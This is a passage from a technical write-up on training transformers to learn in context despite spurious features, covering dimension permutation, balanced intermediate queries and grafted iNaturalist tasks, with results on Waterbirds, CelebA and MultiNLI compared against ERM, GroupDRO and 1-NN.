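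The shuffle does not change the distance between any two images in a sequence, so a procedure that compares the query with the labelled examples works equally well under every order. For example, 1-NN makes the same predictions with or without the shuffle.

With permutation, accuracy depended strongly on the context. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The test sequences were not shuffled, because the original order is one of the possible orders.

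| Context examples | 4 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard training | 87.0% | 84.8% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Transformer, with permutation | 70.9% | 83.2% | 86.9% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| 1-NN | 65.3% | 82.8% | 87.5% | 92.0% | 93.4% |

With 4 examples, the permuted transformer was 16 points less accurate than the standard one because it could no longer use a stored rule. It overtook the standard transformer between 32 and 64 examples. From 32 examples on, its accuracy was within a point of 1-NN's, but the two may use different procedures.

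### Rotations and random projections

Harutyunyan and colleagues first considered rotating the embeddings. A rotation preserves the distances between embeddings but makes each new coordinate a mixture of all the old ones. Generating a random 768-by-768 rotation matrix for every sequence slowed training too much, so they tried storing 10,000 matrices and reusing them. But 4,795 images and 10,000 rotations give only about 48 million distinct inputs, which the transformer could still partly memorise. In a run of 2 million sequences, each input would appear about 21 times.

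Permutations take little compute to generate, and 768 coordinates have about 10^1,884 possible orders, so practically every sequence gets an order that is never repeated. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) uses the same principle in a synthetic classification problem. It draws new class vectors at random for each context, so a training run includes about 400 million different labelling rules, too many to store in the weights.

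Dimension permutation resembles an earlier method. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) made many tasks from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by multiplying the images by random matrices and shuffling which label went with which digit. A transformer trained on a few of these tasks memorised them and did not improve as it received more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, which did not help on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks, it could learn new ones, and it reached 62% accuracy on ten classes of clothing images after 99 examples. By that standard, 10,000 stored rotations may have been close to the threshold, though the threshold probably depends on the data and the model.

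Preventing memorisation can make it harder for a transformer to start learning. In one run by Kirsch and colleagues, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Using the same label assignment for part of each batch removed this plateau, and the transformer still learned new tasks. They also applied random projections to embeddings from a pretrained image network, which is closer to the Waterbirds set-up. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, from about 19% to about 45% with roughly 100 examples.

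### Testing for a hidden stored rule

A transformer trained with permutation could in principle still store the Waterbirds rule for the original coordinates. It would use the context to infer how the current sequence had been shuffled, then undo the shuffle. Harutyunyan and colleagues call this data leakage because the model would draw on far more Waterbirds data than its context contains.

A test for leakage gave one of the permutation-trained transformers sequences with randomly rotated embeddings. A random rotation is almost never a permutation, so reordering the coordinates would not recover the original embeddings, and a model that relied on recovering them this way should become less accurate. Accuracy did not change beyond statistical noise, so the test found no sign of leakage. However, rotations preserve distances and angles, so the test would miss any knowledge the model had stored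 about the shape of the Waterbirds data, such as how far apart the two backgrounds typically lie.

Permutation had less effect on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task was to say whether the second sentence contradicts the first. Under otherwise standard training, the permuted transformer reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.3% with two examples and 87.5% with 512. ERM reached 76.4% with two examples, so the transformer probably still got much of its accuracy from its weights. This may be because shuffling an embedding reorders its numbers without changing them. A rule such as "the largest number is above a certain value" gives the same answer in any order, so a transformer can store it in its weights. A rotation would disrupt such a rule, but Harutyunyan and colleagues report the rotation test only for Waterbirds.

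The diversity from permutation is also narrow. The positions of the informative coordinates vary from sequence to sequence, but the task in every Waterbirds sequence is still to identify the kind of bird, and the spurious feature is always the background. The transformer has to use its examples, but standard training does not push it to discount the background, because the background predicts the labels of the training queries as well as those of the examples. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy remained about 5 points below majority-group accuracy.

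On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the person's sex was the spurious feature. Permutation alone did not help. With 512 examples, worst-group accuracy was 26.0% with permutation and 26.2% without it.

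## Can training on one task teach a transformer to discount the spurious feature?

Dimension permutation makes a transformer use its examples, but the training queries still follow the same correlation as the context, so a transformer that relies on the background is usually right. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore kept the usual correlation in the training contexts but drew the queries in equal numbers from all four groups. The transformer will face the same shift between context and queries at test time, and they can create it from training images alone if the backgrounds are annotated.

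Suppose a model uses only the background, and gives the label that usually goes with it a probability of 0.9. If 90% of the queries follow this correlation, the model's average cross-entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a model that always gives each label a probability of 0.5. If only half of the queries follow it, the average rises to 1.20, which is worse than guessing, because a confident error adds much more loss than a confident correct answer removes.

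Researchers had built shifts into training before. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, created virtual test domains within each training batch and looked for updates that improved performance on those as well. Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*, trained models to classify queries using a handful of labelled examples from a different source, such as images with a different kind of noise or characters by a different writer. Well-established methods lost considerable accuracy under this shift. These shifts change how the images look, whereas in Waterbirds only the proportions of the groups change.

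A greater number of training tasks may not be a substitute for shifted queries. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a related problem in which the context examples are clean but an adversary can move the query a limited distance to cause an error. The two classes form Gaussian clusters that have the same shape in every task but a new random orientation. If a sufficiently deep transformer with simplified attention trains on perturbed queries, its error on new tasks exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as

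1/√T + 1/N,

where T is the number of training tasks and N the number of context examples. If it trains on clean queries, a fixed excess error remains even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless the clusters have an especially simple shape.

Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on photographs from Caltech-256 and tested them on classes absent from training. Adversarially perturbing the training queries raised accuracy on perturbed test queries from 23.8% to 62.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 78.0% to 74.6%. This is only an analogy for Waterbirds, where the problem is a correlation that fails at test time rather than a small adversarial perturbation.

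### Intermediate queries

The simplest way to shift the queries is to replace only the last input of each sequence with an image from a balanced draw. However, the standard loss averages the predictions at every position, so the 512 context images also serve as queries, and they still follow the correlation. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this on a harder variant of Waterbirds, Waterbirds-severe. With the full context, the transformer was much more robust than one with standard training, but with shorter contexts it performed about the same. It had apparently learned to discount the background only at the position where doing so reduced the loss.

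Another option is to compute the loss on the last query alone. Each sequence then provides one training prediction instead of 513, which the researchers report slows learning.

Their solution was to add a separate query after every context example and compute the loss only on these intermediate queries. With three context examples, the sequence has nine tokens. The transformer also needs a position index for each token and an attention mask that specifies which tokens each token can draw on.

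| Token | Position index | Tokens it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | x₁ |
| y₁ | 1 | x₁, y₁ |
| q₁ | 2 | x₁, y₁, q₁ |
| x₂ | 2 | x₁, y₁, x₂ |
| y₂ | 3 | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ |
| q₂ | 4 | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, q₂ |
| x₃ | 4 | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃ |
| y₃ | 5 | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃ |
| q₃ | 6 | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃, q₃ |

In general, if the tokens are numbered from 1 to 3n, every third token is a query. Token i can draw on itself and on any earlier token j, unless j is a multiple of 3. Its position index is

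2 × ⌊(i − 1)/3⌋ + (i − 1) mod 3,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The indices skip over the queries, so q₁ and x₂ both have index 2, because either could be the third token in an ordinary sequence. The transformer therefore processes x₂ exactly as if q₁ were absent, and q₂ exactly as if it came at the end of a sequence with two examples.

For n = 3, the loss is

⅓ × [CE(label of q₁, prediction at q₁) + CE(label of q₂, prediction at q₂) + CE(label of q₃, prediction at q₃)].

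Predictions for the context images no longer count toward the loss. A single pass trains the transformer with one, two, three and more examples, and at each length the query is equally likely to follow or break the correlation. With 512 examples, the sequence grows from 1,025 tokens to 1,536.

The queries are training images that are not in the current context. A context of 512 examples uses about 26 of the 56 waterbirds on land, the smallest group. About 128 of the 512 queries must then come from the remaining 30 images, so each appears roughly four times in a single sequence. Without permutation, a transformer could easily memorise these images.

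### Waterbirds and a harder variant

On ordinary Waterbirds, the balanced queries made no measurable difference once the transformer was trained with permutation. With 512 examples, worst-group accuracy was 92.0% with balanced queries and 92.6% with standard training (standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.6 points across five runs). GroupDRO reached 91.1% and ERM 88.5%, while 1-NN was highest at 93.4%.

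The embeddings explain why the methods were so close. Harutyunyan and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to 512 DINOv2 embeddings. The classifiers predicted the kind of bird with about 95% accuracy but the background with only about 65%. With embeddings from ResNet-50, an older image network, the figures were about 85% and 81%. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) found a similar contrast between encoders. With DINOv2, accuracy on waterbirds was 99.4% against water backgrounds and 96.7% against land backgrounds. With CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, it was 92.0% against water and 50.7% against land.

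A transformer at 92% also had little room for improvement. *A²* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 94.0% for a method that uses group labels to retrain only the last layer on top of a DINOv2 network of the same size.

The researchers also tried balancing the context instead of the queries. A transformer trained with permutation on contexts of 128 examples, 32 from each group, reached 90.4%, compared with 90.0% for balanced queries and 128 context examples in the usual unbalanced proportions. Balancing the context therefore gained only 0.4 percentage points on ordinary Waterbirds. It also requires background annotations for every new context, while balancing the queries requires them only during training.

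To make the background matter, Harutyunyan and colleagues created Waterbirds-severe. They added a fixed vector, equal in length to the average image embedding, to the embeddings of images with one background and subtracted it from the embeddings of images with the other. A linear probe could then predict the background with 100% accuracy.

This change makes the background dominate the distances between images. If R is the average length of an embedding, the new vector moves images with opposite backgrounds 2R further apart along one direction. Two ordinary embeddings of average length are never more than 2R apart, so an image's nearest neighbour will almost always share its background. For a waterbird on land, a context of 512 contains about 230 landbirds on land and 26 waterbirds on land. 1-NN is right only if one of those 26 is the closest.

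ERM has a similar problem. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied the max-margin classifier, which is the smallest weight vector that separates the classes by a fixed margin. Logistic regression approaches it when the classes are separable and the penalty on the weights is very small. They rescaled the data so that every direction had the same variance, and showed that in those coordinates the classifier minimises

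the sum over k of vₖ²/λₖ,

where vₖ is the weight on direction k and λₖ is that direction's original variance. Directions with a large variance are therefore cheap to use. In Waterbirds-severe, the added vector creates a variance of R² along a single direction, which is about as much as all 768 original directions can have in total.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-severe. Each transformer was trained on Waterbirds-severe and received only labels in its context.

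| Method | 4 examples | 16 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83.0% | 80.8% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Balanced queries | 82.6% | 81.9% | 81.4% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| Standard training, with permutation | 10.9% | 46.2% | 58.4% | 74.3% | 77.5% |
| Balanced queries, with permutation | 61.9% | 75.9% | 81.9% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| 1-NN | 5.4% | 3.5% | 27.9% | 52.6% | 71.2% |
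| ERM | 6.8% | 1.9% | 35.3% | 45.8% | 75.7% |
| GroupDRO | 7.4% | 2.8% | 17.6% | 65.1% | 86.9% |

Balanced queries helped only when combined with permutation. Without permutation, the transformer doesn't use its context, and balancing the queries amounts to giving the minority groups more weight in an ordinary classifier. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that such weights affect a deep network early in training, but that their effect fades if the network can separate the training data. With permutation, the transformer can't fit the images by memorising them, so the balanced loss continues to influence what it learns.

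With both techniques, the transformer was more accurate than the three conventional methods at every context length. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that the transformer doesn't implement any of them. Its lead over GroupDRO was 23 points with 128 examples but 3 with 512, where the standard deviation across the transformer's runs was 2.7 points.

Whitening the embeddings, which gives all directions equal variance, might provide a stronger simple baseline and narrow the gap to ERM. Holstege and colleagues whitened ResNet-50 embeddings of ordinary Waterbirds and raised a linear probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Whitening requires no group labels, and it would remove the advantage the added vector gets from its length. Nobody appears to have tried it on Waterbirds-severe.

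The conventional methods all score below 8% with contexts of up to 16 examples, then improve sharply at 32. This suggests that the shorter contexts contained no minority examples, probably because 10% of eight images per class rounds down to zero. Without minority examples, the background and the kind of bird predict the labels equally well, so there is no way to tell from the context which to use. The transformer with balanced queries and permutation still reaches 75.9% with 16 examples, so its preference for the bird over the background must have come from training.

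### CelebA and MultiNLI

Harutyunyan and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA faces, where the spurious feature is sex, and on MultiNLI sentence pairs, where it is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". These words are more common in contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 512 examples.

| Method | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.2% | 84.1% |
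| Standard training, with permutation | 26.0% | 87.5% |
| Balanced queries | 27.5% | 86.9% |
| Balanced queries, with permutation | 68.5% | 87.7% |
| 1-NN | 37.8% | 86.5% |
| ERM | 49.9% | 87.6% |
| GroupDRO | 61.5% | 87.2% |

CelebA offers the best support for the method on unaltered embeddings. Permutation and balanced queries each helped little alone, but together they raised worst-group accuracy by 42 points. In the contexts, half of the non-blond people are men, but blond men make up only 5% of all examples and blond women 45%, so a model can do well on average by rarely calling a man blond.

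The transformer's advantage over GroupDRO on CelebA depends on a long context. With 32 to 128 examples, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other, and with 16 or fewer, GroupDRO did better. However, GroupDRO received the sex of every person in the context, while the transformer received only the labels. Even with 512 examples, the transformer misclassified nearly a third of the worst group.

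A larger transformer did worse on CelebA. With 12 layers instead of 6 and 120 million parameters instead of 80 million, balanced queries and permutation gave 55.5%, which is below GroupDRO, and the standard deviation across runs rose from 2.0 to 11.7 points. The researchers had to reduce the batch size from 24 to 8 to fit the model in memory, but kept the learning rate and training length they had chosen for the smaller model, and they suspect this caused the drop. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether larger models are better or worse at discounting the spurious feature, though it does show that the training is sensitive to its settings.

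On MultiNLI, the methods hardly differed. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe their transformer as outperforming the conventional methods, but with 512 examples its lead over ERM was 0.2 points, less than the standard deviation of either. GroupDRO, which was told which sentences contained a negation word, did no better than ERM, so models using these embeddings may rely little on that feature in the first place. Whitening had no significant effect on MultiNLI either. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in their sense and might be needed to judge how the sentences relate. A word like "never" often bears on whether one sentence contradicts another, so it is a less clear-cut spurious feature than a pasted background.

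### The transformer's advantages over the baselines

The transformer had more information than the methods it was compared with. It had already trained on the same dataset, and it benefited from the background annotation of every training image, which the balanced draws used. Its lead on Waterbirds-severe therefore shows that training can produce a procedure specialised for this task, but not that the procedure extracts more from 512 examples than GroupDRO would with the same prior experience.

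Someone who needs only a Waterbirds classifier could use the annotations to train one with GroupDRO, which is simpler. On ordinary Waterbirds, GroupDRO trained on the full annotated training set did about as well as the transformer with 512 examples. Each transformer run took around 18 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The extra effort would be worthwhile if the transformer also worked on tasks for which nobody had annotated the spurious feature.

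Harutyunyan and colleagues also chose hyperparameters, the settings of each training method, by their average performance on the test data. This can inflate results, but it probably favoured the conventional methods, because ERM had four combinations to choose from and GroupDRO had up to 24, while the transformer had three. They also tried choosing with held-out validation images and saw no significant changes. Test-set selection is therefore unlikely to explain the large gaps on Waterbirds-severe and CelebA, but differences of a point or less on the other two datasets are weak evidence that one method is better.

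### Using the learner on other tasks

To find out whether the transformer had learned something more general, the researchers took the version trained on ordinary Waterbirds with balanced queries and permutation and tested it on other tasks without further training.

| Test | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with the two labels swapped | about 2 points lower | about 5 points lower |
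| Pairs of bird species from CUB-200, 100 examples | 99.7% | no spurious feature |
| Pairs of amphibian and mammal categories, 512 examples | 98.5% | no spurious feature |
| Waterbirds-severe | 50% | 0% |
| Predicting the background, which correlates with the bird in the context | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Predicting the background, with all groups equally common in the context | 58.5% | 41.3% |

The first three tests show that the transformer learns from its context. Waterbirds always had the same label in training, but accuracy fell only slightly when the labels were swapped. That small drop suggests that the transformer had partly memorized which label usually goes with which kind of bird. The high accuracy on CUB-200 species is not very surprising, because the bird photographs in Waterbirds come from CUB-200 and most pairs of species are easy to tell apart. The amphibians and mammals, from a collection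 of nature photographs called iNaturalist, are better evidence because the transformer had trained only on birds. However, none of these tasks has a deliberate spurious feature.

The transformer failed when the embedding represented the background differently, even though the task was still to identify the kind of bird and the background was still the spurious feature. On Waterbirds-severe, it classified every majority-group query correctly and every minority-group query incorrectly, as a rule that used only the background would. Even 1-NN reaches 71.2% accuracy in the worst group with 512 examples.

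When the task is to predict the background, the roles are reversed, as described earlier. The bird is now the spurious feature, and a transformer that inferred this from its examples would discount it. Because the queries are balanced, a rule that always followed the bird would have 50% overall accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. The transformer's accuracies are close to these, at 54.4% and 9.3%.

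Harutyunyan and colleagues suspected that the transformer had learned to ignore the background specifically, so they repeated the test with all four groups equally common in the context. The kind of bird then no longer correlated with the label and could not mislead the transformer, but overall accuracy rose only to 58.5%. The embeddings limit what any method could achieve, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the transformer cannot use the background. A linear probe fitted to 512 of the embeddings predicts the background with only about 65% accuracy, so the transformer may have fallen as little as 6 or 7 points short of what was achievable. Results for 1-NN or ERM on the same sequences would show how much of the failure is due to the transformer.

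### Looking for the background inside the network

The researchers also tested whether the transformer's internal representations encode the background. They ran 1,024 sequences through the transformer and recorded how each layer represented the final query. For each layer, they fitted a linear probe to 512 of these representations and measured how well it predicted the background of the other 512. Probe accuracy fell from the input to the final layer in the transformer trained with balanced queries and permutation, but not in the one with standard training.

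Probe accuracy may not show how much a model uses a feature. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed various linguistic properties from a language model's representations and measured how much its word predictions suffered. It found no significant correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much the model depended on it. The standard transformer may therefore retain the background without using it much. The fall in probe accuracy in the other transformer is more informative, because a feature that has disappeared from the final layer can no longer affect the prediction. However, a linear probe would miss information stored in a non-linear form.

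Another difficulty is that a probe for one concept may also use features of a correlated concept, even when the first concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A probe for the background could therefore be partly detecting the kind of bird. Balanced queries, which the researchers used in their other evaluations, largely avoid this problem because they make the background and the kind of bird uncorrelated.

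The background could disappear by the final layers because the transformer always discounts it or because the transformer infers from the context that it should. Even a perfect probe could not establish which. A more direct test would probe the same transformer on sequences in which the background is the label. If the background still faded from layer to layer, the transformer would be removing it regardless of the examples.

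The transfer tests are therefore the better evidence, and they indicate that the transformer learned to discount one feature rather than to detect spurious features. The background was spurious in every training sequence, so always discounting it reduced the loss as much as inferring from the examples that it was unreliable. Even group labels in the context, which mark the background explicitly, did not make the learner more general.

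It remains unclear how a transformer can discount a fixed feature when permutation keeps changing that feature's coordinates. The rotation test suggests that it does not recover the original order, so it may rely on the geometry of the data, which permutation leaves unchanged. In ordinary Waterbirds embeddings, bird type is easy to separate and the background is hard, so a rule such as "use the feature that separates the examples most clearly" would discount the background however the coordinates are ordered. The same rule would produce the two failures in the table. It would use the background on Waterbirds-severe, where the added vector makes the background the clearest feature, and it would use bird type when the task is to predict the background.

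Kumano's theory has a similar limit. Its guarantee for new tasks holds because the clusters always have the same shape, so the weights can be tuned to that shape while the model gets the orientation from the context. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks whose clusters have a different mean or covariance. Permuting the coordinates of a single dataset also produces many orientations of one shape. For the model to benefit from detecting the spurious feature, the training sequences would also have to vary which feature is spurious and how strongly the embeddings represent it, so that no fixed rule for discounting a feature could succeed on all of them.

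## What changes when the transformer is trained on many tasks?

Harutyunyan and colleagues next trained transformers on sequences in which both the task and the spurious feature kept changing, so that a fixed rule for discounting one feature would be useless. Few existing datasets suit this purpose, so they built the tasks from iNaturalist, the collection of nature photographs they had used to test the Waterbirds transformer.

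They kept the 239 categories with at least 500 images and set 48 aside for testing, including all the amphibians and mammals. For each training sequence, they drew two of the other 191 categories at random, and the transformer had to tell them apart. The 191 categories form 18,145 pairs, so each pair came up about 220 times in the 4 million training sequences. Each sequence had 400 context examples, 200 from each category, with an intermediate query after every example. The network and the DINOv2 embeddings were the same as before.

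### Grafting

The pairs of categories have no deliberate spurious feature, so the researchers added one by grafting. For each sequence, they picked a number k between 0 and 199 and randomly selected k of the 768 embedding coordinates. In a few images from each category, they replaced the values at those coordinates with values from images in the other category.

Suppose the two categories are a frog and a toad, each embedding has six numbers, and frogs have high numbers where toads have low ones. Swapping coordinates 2 and 5 between one frog and one toad gives:

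| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| frog 1 | (9, 8, 7, 9, 8, 7) | unchanged |
| frog 2 | (8, 9, 8, 7, 9, 8) | (8, **1**, 8, 7, **3**, 8) |
| toad 1 | (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1) | unchanged |
| toad 2 | (2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2) | (2, **9**, 1, 2, **9**, 2) |

In coordinates 2 and 5, frog 2 now resembles a toad and toad 2 resembles a frog. These two grafted images belong to the minority groups, and the unchanged images belong to the majority groups. A rule that used only coordinates 2 and 5 would mislabel both grafted images, while a rule that used the other four would label every image correctly.

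In the contexts, the researchers grafted 10% of each category, or 20 of the 200 images, so the chosen coordinates indicated the right label for about 90% of the examples. They grafted half of the queries, so those coordinates carried no information about a query's label. The coordinates changed with every sequence, so learning to ignore a particular set would not help the transformer.

The untouched coordinates separate most pairs of categories almost perfectly. Fitting the context well therefore already favours relying on the core feature, as in the favourable version of the two-feature example.

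### Accuracy on new categories

The researchers tested the transformers on pairs drawn from the 48 held-out categories. The table gives minority-group accuracy, which here means accuracy on grafted queries. "Group labels" means that the method also received the group of every context example.

| Method | Group labels | 32 examples | 128 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
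| Standard training, with permutation | no | 96.2% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Balanced queries | no | 94.6% | 95.3% | 94.9% |
| Balanced queries, with permutation | no | 96.6% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| The same, with repeated-example queries | no | 96.9% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| The same, with repeated-example queries | yes | 97.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 1-NN | no | 97.2% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| ERM | no | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
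| GroupDRO | yes | 97.4% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

Training on many pairs made the transformer use its context even without dimension permutation, which had not happened on Waterbirds. With balanced queries and no permutation, accuracy rose from 91.8% with 4 in-context examples to 95.3% with 256. This is probably because a category can be class 0 in one sequence and class 1 in another, so a transformer that has memorised what a mallard looks like still needs the context to determine which label mallards have in that sequence.

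Permutation still cut the error rate at 400 examples from 5.1% to about 1.5%. Without permutation, the transformer can store which coordinates distinguish the 191 training categories, which is less useful for categories absent from training. Accuracy on new images of the training categories was always around 99.5% to 100%, so the errors came mostly from the change of categories.

Results for contexts with fewer than 20 examples provide little evidence about spurious features, because the researchers graft no images when a category has fewer than ten.

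### Queries that repeat an example

The first of two additions to the training method gave each intermediate query a 25% chance of being replaced by a copy of a randomly chosen earlier image in the context. This was meant to encourage induction heads, a mechanism that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes in language models.

An attention head lets one token draw information from others. An induction head works with a second head in an earlier layer, which copies information from each token into the one after it. When a token A appears for the second time, the induction head attends to the token B that followed A the first time and raises the predicted probability of B. In a sequence of labelled images, A is an image and B is its label. If the query is an exact copy of the seventh context image, the induction head attends to the seventh label token, which already contains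 information about that image, and copies the label.

As noted earlier, copies help by making the matching trivial at first. When Bratulić and colleagues tracked attention during training, heads that attended to the previous token formed only in the model that had seen exact copies. They also tried classifying brain recordings from people the model had not seen, where chance accuracy was 33%. On one dataset, accuracy was 33.8% with repeated classes alone, 38.8% when they also swapped some labels, and 47.7% when they added copies.

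In the iNaturalist experiment, copies mainly saved training time. Training loss typically plateaus before in-context learning appears. With copies, the plateau ended after about 3,000 steps, compared with about 10,000 without them. A full run takes 125,000 steps at 32 sequences per step, or about 12 hours, so copies saved roughly 40 minutes. They had at most a small effect on final accuracy. With permutation and no group labels, copies changed accuracy at 400 examples from 98.55% to 98.61%, which is less than the variation between runs.

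Faster escape could be more valuable for longer contexts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. If the same held here, four times as many examples would make the wait 16 times as long.

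Mixing different kinds of tasks can also shorten the plateau. In *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024), a transformer had to work out from five examples which word to select from a list. When trained on only one version of this problem, it stayed on the plateau for more than 180,000 steps. Adding a second version reduced this to 3,200 steps. The iNaturalist tasks differ less in kind, since in each one the transformer must separate two species with a grafted feature.

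### Group labels in the context

The second addition was to give the transformer the group of each context example. The researchers took two fixed vectors, u for the label and v for the spurious feature, and made the token after each image

(2y − 1)u + (2s − 1)v.

Let y = 1 for a toad, and let s = 1 if the chosen coordinates have toad-like values. The token is u + v for an ordinary toad, −u − v for an ordinary frog, u − v for a grafted toad and −u + v for a grafted frog. The query has no such token, so the transformer still has to infer the label from the query's embedding.

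With permutation and balanced queries, group labels raised accuracy at 400 examples from 98.55% to 99.00%, and adding repeated-example queries raised it to 99.06%. The total gain is only about half a percentage point, but it removes about a third of the errors.

Group labels probably help because they reveal which coordinates have been grafted. The average grafted frog should differ from the average ordinary frog mainly at those coordinates, so the transformer could find them by comparing the two averages. Without group labels, it has to detect that 20 of the 200 frogs share toad-like values at the same coordinates.

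On Waterbirds, by contrast, group labels did not improve worst-group accuracy. With permutation and 256 examples, it was 92.1% without group labels and 92.0% with them. The transformer could learn what to discount during training, so group labels in the context added little.

CelebA fits this explanation less well. It is also a single task with a fixed spurious feature, but group labels helped considerably, especially in short contexts. With permutation, they raised worst-group accuracy from 27.0% to 39.2% with 16 examples, from 37.3% to 46.1% with 32, and from 68.5% to 69.6% with 512.

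One untested explanation is that the difference may depend on how easily the transformer can find the spurious feature after permutation has moved its coordinates. On ordinary Waterbirds, the transformer can use the clearer feature, the kind of bird, without locating the background. If sex and hair colour are harder to tell apart in the CelebA embeddings, a few annotated faces would help the transformer separate them, and the benefit of annotation would shrink as the context grew.

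A transformer trained with group labels also needs them in every new context. Only the version without group labels would be useful when nobody knows what the spurious feature is. Its accuracy with 400 examples was 98.6%, between ERM and 1-NN.

### From grafted features to real backgrounds

A transformer that copes with grafted coordinates might have learned something that applies only to grafting. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore tested the iNaturalist transformers on Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is a real background instead of grafted coordinates. They used at most 256 context examples because this type of transformer performs poorly on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

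| Method, with 256 examples | Group labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on iNaturalist: balanced queries only | no | 84.6% |
| Trained on iNaturalist: standard training, with permutation | no | 89.7% |
| Trained on iNaturalist: balanced queries, with permutation | no | 90.0% |
| Trained on iNaturalist: the same, with repeated-example queries | no | 91.1% |
| Trained on iNaturalist: the same, with repeated-example queries | yes | 92.2% |
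| Trained on Waterbirds: the same, with repeated-example queries | yes | 92.5% |
| 1-NN | no | 92.0% |
| ERM | no | 88.1% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 89.8% |

The best iNaturalist transformer was about as accurate as one trained on Waterbirds. It beat GroupDRO, which receives the same group labels, by 2.4 points, and the best version without group labels beat ERM by 3.0 points. Neither transformer had trained on Waterbirds, so earlier training on that dataset doesn't explain these gains. This is the study's strongest evidence that training on many tasks can produce a learning procedure that works beyond those tasks.

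However, the transformer led 1-NN by only 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation of either method. From 16 to 256 examples, the two stayed within a point of each other. 1-NN's accuracy shows that a learner can do well on ordinary Waterbirds by comparing whole embeddings, without detecting that the background is spurious. The same transformer almost always failed on the minority groups of Waterbirds-severe, where the background dominates such comparisons.

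The task was also probably somewhat familiar to the transformer, because its training pairs likely included many birds. iNaturalist contains many bird species, and the researchers held out amphibians and mammals but not birds.

### How demanding are the grafted features?

Simple methods do so well on the iNaturalist tasks that the tasks hardly test robustness. ERM, which has no protection against spurious features, reached 98.4% on grafted queries. Standard training with permutation reached 98.2%, although its training queries followed the same correlation as the context. Balancing the queries, which had added 42 points on CelebA when combined with permutation, added only 0.4 points here and 0.3 on transfer to Waterbirds.

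A calculation shows why grafting misleads so little. Let δⱼ be the difference between the average frog and the average toad at coordinate j. When a grafted frog is the query, its expected squared distance from an ordinary frog and from an ordinary toad both include the usual variation between images. Roughly, the remaining parts are

distance from an ordinary frog: the sum of δⱼ² over the grafted coordinates

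distance from an ordinary toad: the sum of δⱼ² over all the other coordinates.

The frog is closer as long as the grafted coordinates account for less than half of the total. Because the researchers chose the coordinates at random, their expected share is k/768, which is at most 26% and averages 13% over sequences. A grafted frog is therefore still much more like a frog than a toad, and a method that gives all coordinates similar weight will usually label it correctly. Grafting more than half of the coordinates would reverse this and make the test much harder.

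This makes it hard to tell what the transformer learned. Since the grafted coordinates change every time, it cannot have succeeded by ignoring a fixed set of them. But it could have learned a general rule that never identifies the spurious coordinates, such as following the majority of informative ones. The gain from group labels is some evidence that it learned more than such a rule, because group labels would not help a transformer that only followed the majority. However, the gain only shows that the transformer can use annotations of the spurious feature, which is easier than finding that feature without annotations.

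Two further tests would help. One is to run the Waterbirds-trained transformer on grafted pairs. It reached 98.5% on pairs of amphibians and mammals without grafting, and if it did nearly as well with it, training on many tasks would explain little of the performance on grafted pairs. The other is to test the iNaturalist transformer on predicting the Waterbirds background, with the kind of bird as the spurious feature. Harutyunyan and colleagues reported this role swap only for the transformer trained on Waterbirds.

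The experiment also cannot show how much the number of tasks contributed. The researchers always used 191 training categories, and when they moved from Waterbirds to iNaturalist, the images, the number of tasks and the spurious features all changed. A transformer trained on 10 categories might have done as well or much worse.

The spurious features varied only in the number of grafted coordinates. Minority examples always made up 10% of the context, and the same operation produced every spurious feature. The paper acknowledges that this choice probably affects what the transformer learns, and suggests varying the strength of the correlation, using several spurious features at once and changing how clearly each feature separates the classes.

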